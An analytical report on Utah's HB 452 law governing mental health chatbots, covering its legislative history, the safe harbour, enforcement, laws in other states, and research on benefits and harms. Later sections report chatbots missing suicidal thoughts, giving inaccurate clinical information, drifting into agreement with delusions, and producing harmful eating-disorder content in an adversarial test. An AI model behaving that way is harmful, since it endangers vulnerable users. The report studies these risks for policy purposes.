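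Even some licensing claims may fall outside the defence. An older version of the *Utah Mental Health Professional Practice Act* defines unlawful conduct by reference to section 58-1-501 and also to section 58-60-109, which the defence does not mention. If that definition is still in force, the state might be able to bring a claim under section 58-60-109.

Summaries by MultiState, WSGR Data Advisor and the National Law Review also name the wrong agency for filing, the Division of Consumer Protection. The mistake is easy to make because HB 452 uses "the division" for two different agencies. In the chapter of consumer rules, it means the Division of Consumer Protection. But the defence is in Title 58 of the code, where the Utah Legislature defines "division" as the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's web page *Mental Health Chatbot* (2025) confirms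 that suppliers may file there from May 7, 2025.

A supplier that makes this mistake could lose the defence, which requires, among other things, filing with the correct division. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) also requires the supplier to acknowledge that it "might not qualify" if the form and policy fall short of the requirements at the time of filing. Accepting a policy does not make the chatbot a licensed therapist, and the division can still bring a case against a supplier that has filed a policy.

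### What changed in the legislature

Some of the office's ideas had been weakened before the bill became public. The version introduced in the Utah Legislature, dated February 7, 2025, already made the priority on well-being part of an optional policy and allowed the audits to be internal. It also included the "no greater risk" test. These choices were made during drafting, between the year-end report and early February, not through public amendments.

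The introduced version offered developers much more protection than the final law. If a supplier took reasonable care to follow its policy, a court would have presumed that it had not broken the licensing laws unless the other side proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). A separate presumption would have protected it against claims of negligence in developing, deploying or monitoring the chatbot. Overcoming either presumption required "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. A family suing over a suicide, for example, could have faced that higher standard.

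Moss's first substitute, a full replacement text that the Utah Legislature dated February 18, removed the negligence protection. It also turned the licensing presumption into an affirmative defence, which the supplier must prove, and required full compliance with the policy instead of reasonable care. It added the duty to file the policy and the condition that the policy ensure compliance with federal health privacy and security rules. According to LegiPlex's *Utah House Bill HB0452* (2025), the bill went to a committee on February 20, so Moss had rewritten the safe harbour before any committee took up the bill.

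The same substitute deleted an exception that would have let suppliers share health information with genuine researchers. MultiState still listed a research exception when the law took effect, but the enrolled bill has none. A supplier therefore cannot send a university its users' conversations for a study, even if the users agree, unless another exception applies. The deletion protects privacy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to gather good evidence on how often chatbots harm people, which the office had struggled to find.

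Later changes mostly concerned data. The second substitute, dated February 20, let suppliers share personal data with associated companies "in the ordinary course of business" if they followed federal health privacy and security rules. Five days later, according to the Utah Legislature's text, Moss proposed the House amendment that limited this sharing to contractors the chatbot needs to function. The amendment also redefined generative AI as a system designed to simulate human conversation, the definition SB 226 uses.

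A House committee approved the bill on February 26, the House sent it to the Senate on February 28, and a Senate committee cleared it on March 4. On March 5, 23 days after the bill's introduction, the Secretary of the Senate informed the Speaker of the House that the Senate had passed it (Flowers, 2025). Utah News Dispatch reported that it passed unanimously. The enrolled bill shows signs of haste. Its opening summary still refers to "rebuttable presumptions," and its definitions include a term for scientific research that no other provision uses.

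### How far the study shaped the law

MultiState calls the law the result of the office's work with mental health stakeholders. The Future of Privacy Forum says more cautiously that the consultation and the ElizaChat agreement "helped shape" the law's passage. The office took part before the bill existed, telling legislators in its year-end report that it was "currently iterating on legislative language". It also had allies in the legislature, since HB 452's sponsors, Moss and Senator Kirk Cullimore, had sponsored the 2024 law that created the office.

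The introduced bill is the best evidence of the office's influence on the text. Its two presumptions, one against licensing claims and the other against negligence claims, matched the two protections in the year-end report. The licensing provision also addressed the legal uncertainty the office had identified for companies whose chatbots did a therapist's work. A consumer protection bill probably would not have included such a provision without the office's study.

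The evidence is weaker for the rules on data and disclosure. Moss's stated concerns about sensitive data, advertising and deceptive practices resemble the office's, but legislators could have had them without a study. MultiState calls privacy and transparency requirements "the low-hanging fruit of AI regulation". SB 149 had already required businesses to disclose their use of AI when asked. The office's year-end proposal on disclosure concerned an app's abilities and limits, not whether it was human. The "no greater risk" test does not appear in the year-end report.

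No provision clearly depends on a particular finding. The survey's figure on client harm might have persuaded legislators to act, but they could not have used it to decide how often a chatbot should remind people that it is AI, or how large a fine should be. The study probably influenced the law mainly by defining the problem and supplying a first design for the safe harbour. Even its influence on the safe harbour was limited. On February 18, less than three months after the deadline for the office's year-end report, a substitute bill removed the negligence protection that the office had proposed.

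## What has happened since the law took effect

### Filings and enforcement

The state has published very little about how HB 452 works in practice. Suppliers have been able to file safety policies since May 7, 2025, but the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's web page on mental health chatbots has no list or count of those that have. There is no readily available record of a fine or lawsuit under the chatbot rules. This is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a small administrative fine might never reach the news.

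The public can probably request the policies. According to the December 2025 version of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's filing form, a supplier's application is a public record, except for information that state law protects. The form also has a space for a filing number, so the division should be able to say how many policies it has received.

The $400 filing fee is trivial for most companies, but the required certification may deter more of them. The supplier must certify that its product meets the law's definition of a mental health chatbot, which would make it hard to argue later that the rules on data, advertising and disclosure do not apply. A company that calls its product a wellness companion would, by filing, give up that argument in return for a defence against a charge of unlicensed practice. The defence is less useful if the state rarely brings such charges over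 chatbots.

The division seems to have adapted the form from one for human applicants. The form requires anyone without a Social Security number to send alternative documents, such as a passport copy and a letter from a Utah employer. It also twice cites the wrong code section for the policy that suppliers must attach, but the affidavit cites the right one, so the mistakes are probably harmless.

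### The 2026 legislative session

Utah's legislature appears to have left HB 452 unchanged in its 2026 session. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), a page in a legal database, still has the 2025 wording of the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI. Ungovr, which tracks state AI laws, lists four that Utah enacted in 2026, covering the origin of digital content, AI-altered likenesses, health insurers' use of AI and the office's own powers.

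The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which changed the office's powers, took effect on May 6. It created joint interpretation agreements, in which the office, a state agency and a company settle how an existing law applies to the company's product. A supplier unsure whether its app counts as a mental health chatbot could, in principle, ask for one. The law also removed the office's duty to work with companies in the learning laboratory to "establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". The office must still report outcomes to legislators, but without agreed benchmarks, outsiders will find it harder to judge a pilot like ElizaChat's.

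Legislators came close to regulating a wider group of products. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 438 would have set disclosure and data protection rules for companion chatbots, which simulate relationships and feelings, with extra safety duties for operators serving minors. According to an AI-generated summary on the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, the office would also have studied broader chatbot safety standards and reported back in late 2026. The House passed the bill 68 to 1. Senator Cullimore, who had also sponsored HB 452, proposed a fifth substitute on the evening of March 5, but the Senate did not pass the bill before the session ended.

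By then, Utah also faced federal opposition to state AI regulation. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reported that the White House had written to Utah strongly opposing a separate proposal aimed at AI developers. A December 2025 executive order had also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, warns that Utah's chatbot law could become a target if federal officials consider its safety protocols excessive. Because those protocols are optional, the law seems less vulnerable to a federal challenge than an outright ban would be.

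On its page of study topics, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy marks mental health as complete and lists the law and the guidance letter as the results, without assessing how either has worked. In 2025, it studied how people can tell authentic media from AI-generated media. Its 2026 topics are healthcare AI, AI agents that act on a person's behalf, and liability when AI contributes to harm. The work on liability could revisit a duty of care for developers and protection from negligence claims, both of which legislators left out of HB 452.

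Public copies of the office's annual reports to the legislature for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, if they exist, so it is unclear whether the office has told legislators anything about how HB 452 is working.

### Limits in other states

Nevada and Illinois adopted stricter rules within months of Utah's law. Both have banned AI apps that offer mental health treatment, according to CLEAR's *Regulation of AI therapy apps*. New York chose to regulate AI companions. The table draws on Aldhalimi's comparison of the four states.

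| Law and effective or enactment date | Approach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Allows mental health chatbots, with binding rules on data, advertising and disclosure | $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada, AB 406 (July 2025) | Bars companies from offering AI that delivers mental health care; also restricts clinicians and schools | $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, HB 1806 (August 2025) | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals and restricts their use of AI | $10,000 per violation |
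| New York, companion law (November 2025) | Requires repeated disclosure and a safety protocol for users at risk of suicide | $15,000 per day |

In Illinois, a therapist may use AI for administrative and supplementary tasks but not for diagnosis, treatment planning or therapeutic communication. The law does not cover physicians, so a psychologist who uses AI to help treat a patient risks a penalty that a psychiatrist would not face. It also makes no exception for tools that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Nevada's law covers psychiatrists. It also bars AI from doing the work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker, which would leave less room for a pilot like ElizaChat's.

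Aldhalimi points out that rules for clinicians do not cover the chatbots patients use outside the clinic. Someone in Illinois can still confide at home in a chatbot that is not sold as therapy. Utah's HB 452 does regulate the product, but it includes no assessment of whether the product is clinically safe.

Other states do not seem to have copied Utah's safe harbour. New York's disclosure rule resembles Utah's but is stricter. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours during long use. New York also requires a safety protocol. California has required crisis prevention protocols and annual reports for companion chatbots since January 2026, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies. Digital Health Insights describes a trend in state laws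 taking effect between summer 2026 and early 2027 towards allowing AI for administration and communication but limiting its clinical role. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board has summarised Utah's law in a few bullet points, in a document that also reproduces the Illinois act.

Legal protection for developers was already unusual when Utah acted. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) found 143 relevant bills introduced across the 50 states between January 2022 and May 2025, of which 20 had become law. Only 11 of the 143 addressed liability for harm caused by AI, including bills that increase liability as well as bills that offer a defence. The review also found that legislators seldom drew on the views of clinicians or patients, which makes Utah's consultation an exception.

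### How voluntary the safety measures are

Aldhalimi's main criticism of HB 452 is that requiring safety measures only for a legal defence "essentially makes the law's clinical safety measures voluntary". A supplier that does not want the defence does not have to test its chatbot, plan for emergencies or consult a therapist. KUER (2025), however, reported that a product cannot pose a greater risk than a human therapist and must involve therapists in its development, as though both rules applied to every supplier.

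Aldhalimi also objects that the law never defines meaningful clinical involvement, so a supplier could meet the condition with very little input from professionals. The filing form supports this objection. Suppliers "may" list up to three therapists "involved in the development and review of the policy", but the form doesn't require them to, and it covers work on the policy document, not on the chatbot.

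The criticism is accurate about the text of the law, but suppliers are slightly less free than "voluntary" suggests. A company whose chatbot does a therapist's work still risks a charge of unlicensed practice, and the defence is valuable to a company that takes this risk seriously. The incentive is much weaker for a company selling general emotional support, whose users may be just as distressed, because it can avoid diagnosis and treatment.

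Boyd and de Lacy make the office's case for the safe harbour in their 2026 commentary. According to the Huntsman Mental Health Institute's summary, they argue that governments cannot entirely stop people from using AI for mental health, and that tight restrictions could leave people without safer, specialised tools and push them towards riskier general-purpose chatbots. They want regulators to weigh benefits as well as risks. Boyd had made a similar point in May 2025, telling Pluribus News that the benefits go to places that "enable responsible experiments".

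Their argument holds only if people who lose a specialised chatbot turn to general-purpose ones, and if those are more dangerous than the one they lost. Each claim needs separate evidence.

### Where Ash's users went

In January 2026, the American company Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its generative AI app for emotional support, from the UK market. It cited uncertainty over whether regulators would treat the app as a well-being product or a medical device. No regulator had banned Ash, but its users lost access much as they would under a ban, while ChatGPT and similar products stayed available. The withdrawal is therefore a partial test of where people turn when they lose access to such an app.

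Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed former users of Ash in February and March for *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*. They emailed 7,415 randomly chosen adults who had used the app in its last 90 days, and 393 replied. Of these, 384 named the source of support they had relied on most since the withdrawal.

| Main source of support after Ash | Share |
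| --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI | 27.1% |
| None sought | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 8.1% |
| Other mental health or well-being apps | 5.5% |
| National Health Service | 4.9% |

The remaining respondents named sources such as books, support groups and online forums. When people could choose several sources, 40.4% included general-purpose AI. Those who used it for mental health mostly cited instant access (78.3%) and cost (73.9%), and only 18.5% said it felt more helpful than the alternatives. These answers fit the office's prediction reasonably well. However, almost as many people sought no support at all, an outcome that the summary of the office's argument leaves out.

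The survey cannot show that the withdrawal caused any of this. It had no question about whether people were already using ChatGPT alongside Ash, so some of the 27.1% may not have changed their habits. The response rate was 5.3%, and the people who replied had used Ash for a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who did not reply. They were probably more likely to miss Ash and look for a substitute.

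Slingshot had a financial and reputational interest in the result, which the paper discloses. Slingshot's staff sent the invitations, the company employed the lead author, and only one of the five authors was an academic with no tie to it. The paper still reports answers that were unflattering to Ash. Among 272 written comments, 62 described general-purpose AI as worse than Ash, 43 found it adequate or comparable, and 9 criticised Ash itself.

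The survey also did not test the second part of the office's argument. Respondents gave their opinions of ChatGPT and similar products, but Stamatis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was harmed after switching.

### Whether the law reaches ChatGPT

By the office's argument, its own law may also have a gap. If HB 452 does not cover general-purpose chatbots, it puts duties on specialised products but not on the riskier ones that people might use instead.

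OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, so whether the law covers ChatGPT depends on two tests in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025): whether its conversations resemble those with a therapist, and whether a reasonable person would believe that it "can or will" help with a mental health condition.

ChatGPT could plausibly pass both. It will discuss a user's panic attacks at length, and many people evidently believe that such conversations help. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users had used these systems for mental health. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults, 13% of whom had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Of those, 93% found it helpful. A lawyer could use such figures to argue that it is reasonable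 to believe these conversations help.

The history of the law suggests a narrower reading. When the office launched, Fierce Healthcare reported that the office did not intend to regulate applications like ChatGPT. The licensing division's web page paraphrases the definition as a product that a reasonable person would believe "is designed to" diagnose, treat or improve mental health. ChatGPT probably would not fit that description, because people can find it helpful without believing it was designed for therapy. The statute overrides the web page, but the paraphrase may show how officials understand the law.

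Until a court or the state decides whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, their makers have little reason to comply. Critics cited by CLEAR complain that these chatbots remain largely unregulated across the states. HB 438 might have regulated some of them in Utah, depending on which products counted as companions.

### Newer evidence on benefits

The cautious optimism in the guidance letter rested on two studies that did not test a generative chatbot giving therapy to patients. Better evidence has appeared since, including a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, which Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Therabot's developers adapted two language models using expert-selected transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy and added a separate model to screen messages for signs of crisis. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational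 Safety Monitoring*, a 2026 paper on monitoring such products, describes early randomised trials as showing significant reductions in symptoms. Users reported levels of trust comparable to those in traditional therapy.

These trials support the office's view that some chatbots can help, but there are still few such trials. Of the 27 studies in *Barriers and Facilitators*, 14 raised the lack of randomised trials as a problem and 16 raised small or unrepresentative samples.

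In a larger study of Ash, *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spent ten weeks following 305 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. During use, depression scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.77, which researchers conventionally call large or nearly large. Both improvements lasted to the end of the study, but without a control group, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to Ash.

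Nobody knows how these people would have done without Ash. They joined while their symptoms were bad, and many people in that position improve anyway. The researchers recorded whether participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, either of which could also explain some of the change. The researchers started with 1,808 user records and included only people who met the criteria and completed at least one follow-up. According to the earlier guidance letter, this kind of selection can make a product look better than it is. Even with this selection, Hull and colleagues classed 147 of the 305 as non-responders.

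Slingshot researchers co-wrote this study too. Its title presents Ash as a treatment that reduces depression and anxiety, whereas the British survey describes the app as a tool for everyday emotional difficulties. This difference helps explain why a regulator might struggle to classify Ash. In Utah, a claim that it reduces depression would count strongly towards classifying it as a mental health chatbot.

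### Newer evidence on harm

Hull and colleagues also tested how Ash's underlying model responded to ten messages from imaginary users, covering suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, obsessive-compulsive disorder and mania. They generated 100 replies to each message and had another AI system judge them. The judge found 87.7% of the replies suitable, which Hull and colleagues describe as within the range reported for human therapists. Ash's safety filter blocked all of the unsuitable replies, about 123 out of 1,000.

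A result like this would be weak proof that a chatbot poses "no greater risk" than a therapist, which a supplier must show to use HB 452's defence. Ten prepared messages cannot show what happens over weeks of conversation, when a chatbot may gradually start to agree with a delusion. The test does show how much can depend on the filter, which HB 452 does not require suppliers outside the safe harbour to install.

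In actual use, the filter flagged 76 sessions, about 1% of the total, and clinicians confirmed that each user had received details of a crisis line or emergency service. But the study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders, so it provides little evidence about the users most likely to be seriously harmed.

Other specialised chatbots have a less reassuring record. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. Most of the chatbots had some technical safeguard, and 12 used a model that developers had trained further on selected data. But their procedures for referring a user in crisis were mostly underdeveloped, and human oversight was limited. Some missed suicidal thoughts or gave inaccurate clinical information. A specialised purpose therefore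 does not make a chatbot safe, which weakens the office's case unless the safe harbour's conditions change how companies build their chatbots.

The evidence against general-purpose chatbots is worrying but hard to compare with this. Shumate and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which generative AI tools produced harmful eating disorder content in 74 of 180 samples. The group set out to provoke bad answers, and the models it tested are now out of date. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that researchers have linked general-purpose chatbots to psychosis and suicide. Calculating a rate of harm from such reports would require knowing how many people used the same products safely.

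Average results can also hide harm to particular groups, as the guidance letter warned. One study in *Barriers and Facilitators* found systematically worse outcomes for men, adolescents, and users from the Middle East and North Africa. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that few studies systematically monitored harmful events, so such harm may go unnoticed. HB 452's consumer rules do not require suppliers to report harmful events to the state.
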